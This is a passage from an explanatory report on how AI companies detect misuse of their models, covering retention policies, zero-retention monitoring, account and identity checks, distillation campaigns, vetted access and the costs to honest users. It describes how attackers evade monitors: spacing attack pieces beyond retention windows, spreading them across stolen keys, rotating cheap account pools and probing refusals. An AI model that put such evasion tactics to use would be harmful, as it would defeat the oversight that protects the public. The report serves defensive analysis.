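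| Service | Normal storage of prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | up to 30 days | none stored under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | at least 30 days | a temporary zero-retention option for some Fable customers |
| Claude consumer plans | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
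| OpenAI API | up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | none stored under zero retention, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |

If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Both companies can keep data longer to comply with the law or deal with abuse.

These retention periods limit what a monitor can connect. If an attacker sends four pieces through an API at intervals of 31 days, the attack takes about three months, and no two pieces need to be in storage at the same time. A single flag would spoil this plan, because the flagged piece could remain available for two years, so the attacker has another reason to keep every piece ordinary.

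With zero retention, users don't have to wait for their history to be deleted, and some have chosen it for that reason. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic closed the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero retention.

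Honest customers have good reasons to want zero retention too. Banks and hospitals, for example, may have promised not to share their clients' records with outside companies. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of them. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees don't have to read anything.

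Until that system is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible organisations to use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. Real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic, but investigators have no stored conversations to search.

OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction alone. The new system compares related interactions, which stay on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer controls. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert but can't read the conversation.

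Both designs give the monitor a history again, though perhaps only one customer's at a time. If a monitor analyzes each customer's logs separately, an attacker with stolen access to four companies could send one piece of an attack through each. Warnings sent to the customer are useful to a bank whose access key has been stolen, but they would also tell a dishonest customer what to change to avoid detection. Customers also have to provide the staff who review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

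### Making accounts harder to replace

Traffic alone can't expose the attacker that Sun and colleagues studied, so AI companies can also use payment details, identity documents and knowledge of who their customers are. Email providers made a similar change when they began to authenticate senders.

Charging for accounts makes it harder for an attacker to open many unconnected ones, since a company can link accounts that use the same card. But the operators of account networks use stolen cards, and some campaigns have paid with virtual cards, which can have a different number for each account. Other attackers avoid opening accounts. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key comes with its owner's good record, so that history helps only if the monitor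 detects that the behaviour has changed.

Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to keep opening accounts under invented identities. Anthropic can require a check when it detects signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it closes accounts that fail. An attacker who makes only a few ordinary-looking requests may never face one. Resellers weaken the checks further, because someone else can use an account after the reseller passes the check.

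Resale also makes an account's history less reliable. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A monitor that keeps one history per account would treat these customers as a single person. If the reseller rotated its customers across many accounts, the monitor would also split each customer's requests across several histories.

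The largest known networks of fraudulent accounts belong to distillation campaigns, in which AI labs collect Claude's answers to train their own models. The table shows three campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The last column is calculated as if each campaign used its accounts equally.

| Laboratory | Period | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
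| Alibaba | busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account means an attacker can't ask as often as he likes without using more accounts. At 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. The same limit would not have affected Moonshot, whose accounts sent fewer requests than many honest programmers do.

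Replacing accounts seems to be easy for a well-funded organisation. One of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic closed this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Throwaway phone numbers cost less than 30 cents each, as noted earlier, so verifying 5,000 accounts by phone would cost under $1,500. Cards and connections would add to this, but Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, so even a much higher cost per account would have been small per exchange.

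With vetted access, a company doesn't have to treat an attacker and an honest expert alike when they ask the same question. It can answer a question from an approved partner that it would refuse from a stranger. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only approved partners can use Mythos.

Anthropic reported no misuse of Mythos in its cases from December 2025 to August 2026. But few people had access to it, so this is only modest evidence that vetting works. A partner's employee could misuse that access, or someone could steal it.

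Attackers can also move to a model with weaker protection. A researcher working on bird flu spent several weeks planning experiments with two older Claude models because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the older models gave limited help, so the safeguards still reduced what the researcher gained. The AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

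None of these measures applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider receives the requests, so there is no account to check or history to search. The measures help only when an attacker's task still needs a model he can't run himself.

### Giving the attacker less feedback

Attackers learn from refusals in practice as well as in simulations. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, and the laboratory then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. The platform for virus researchers also adapted to refusals. It sent more permissive models the questions that Claude was likely to refuse, and its developers wrote an automated test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude.

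The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that an automated search for a jailbreak of deployed classifiers triggers many flags, which is a reason to monitor requests in batches.

A company that acts on such flags immediately helps the attacker learn which requests pass. If it collects the flags and later closes all the linked accounts at once, the attacker can't easily tell which request was flagged. Chen and colleagues suggested a random delay for image classifiers for the same reason.

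Anthropic does something similar against distillation. It tries to connect suspicious accounts to a particular organisation and then act against the whole group, rather than banning them one by one. Anthropic says this makes enforcement more complete, but it should also reveal less about how each account was recognised.

Delaying a response lets the attacker keep receiving answers. At the height of Alibaba's campaign, a one-day delay would have given it nearly 3 million more exchanges. That may be acceptable if the delay leads to the closure of thousands of accounts, since a single exchange is worth very little for training a model. In the espionage campaign, another day could have allowed the theft of another database. An attacker who needs only four answers will have finished before any delayed response.

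The company can also make its answers less useful to attackers without refusing requests. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary is less useful for training another model. Because everyone gets the summary, the company doesn't need to identify the attacker, and he can't learn from how it treats individual users. Honest developers who want to inspect the full reasoning also lose access to it.

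### What honest users give up

Stored history reduces privacy for all users, including the great majority who do nothing suspicious. Anthropic tries to limit this harm for the business customers affected by its 30-day rule. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these customers' stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't change records each access. Ordinary ChatGPT users never had the option of zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

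Honest researchers also have to expect more refusals and investigations. Anthropic has restricted a wide range of biology questions on its newest public models because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Even a detailed investigation may not reveal what someone intends. Two of Anthropic's cases involved scientists who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. They described mainly medical aims, but the same methods could produce harmful substances. The classifier allowed most of the work because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic eventually closed the accounts because the scientists evaded its rules about supported countries. Anthropic does not claim that any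 of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

Restricting access by country is easier to enforce than restricting it by intention, but it excludes every honest scientist in the restricted countries. Anthropic concluded from these cases that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users, with access based partly on information about their institutions. Researchers at a well-known university could presumably qualify more easily than independent researchers or those at a new company.

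Stronger privacy can make a mistaken flag harder to correct. Human reviewers can clear an honest user by reading the conversation, but under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read it unless the customer shares it. So a hospital that wants to explain a suspicious series of questions might have to disclose the confidential material it chose the system to protect.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. For Claude, an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the photo of the user's identity document and any selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, but it can view them through Persona, for example to consider an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports concerns about such vendors holding so much identity data, and notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face a check.

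Some people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic requires an unexpired government photo ID and doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so a refugee with only temporary papers would fail. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation needs its registration number as well as a personal ID. Users who fail can try again or contact the company, but its main suggestions are to take a better photo or use a different government ID, and neither helps someone without an accepted ID.
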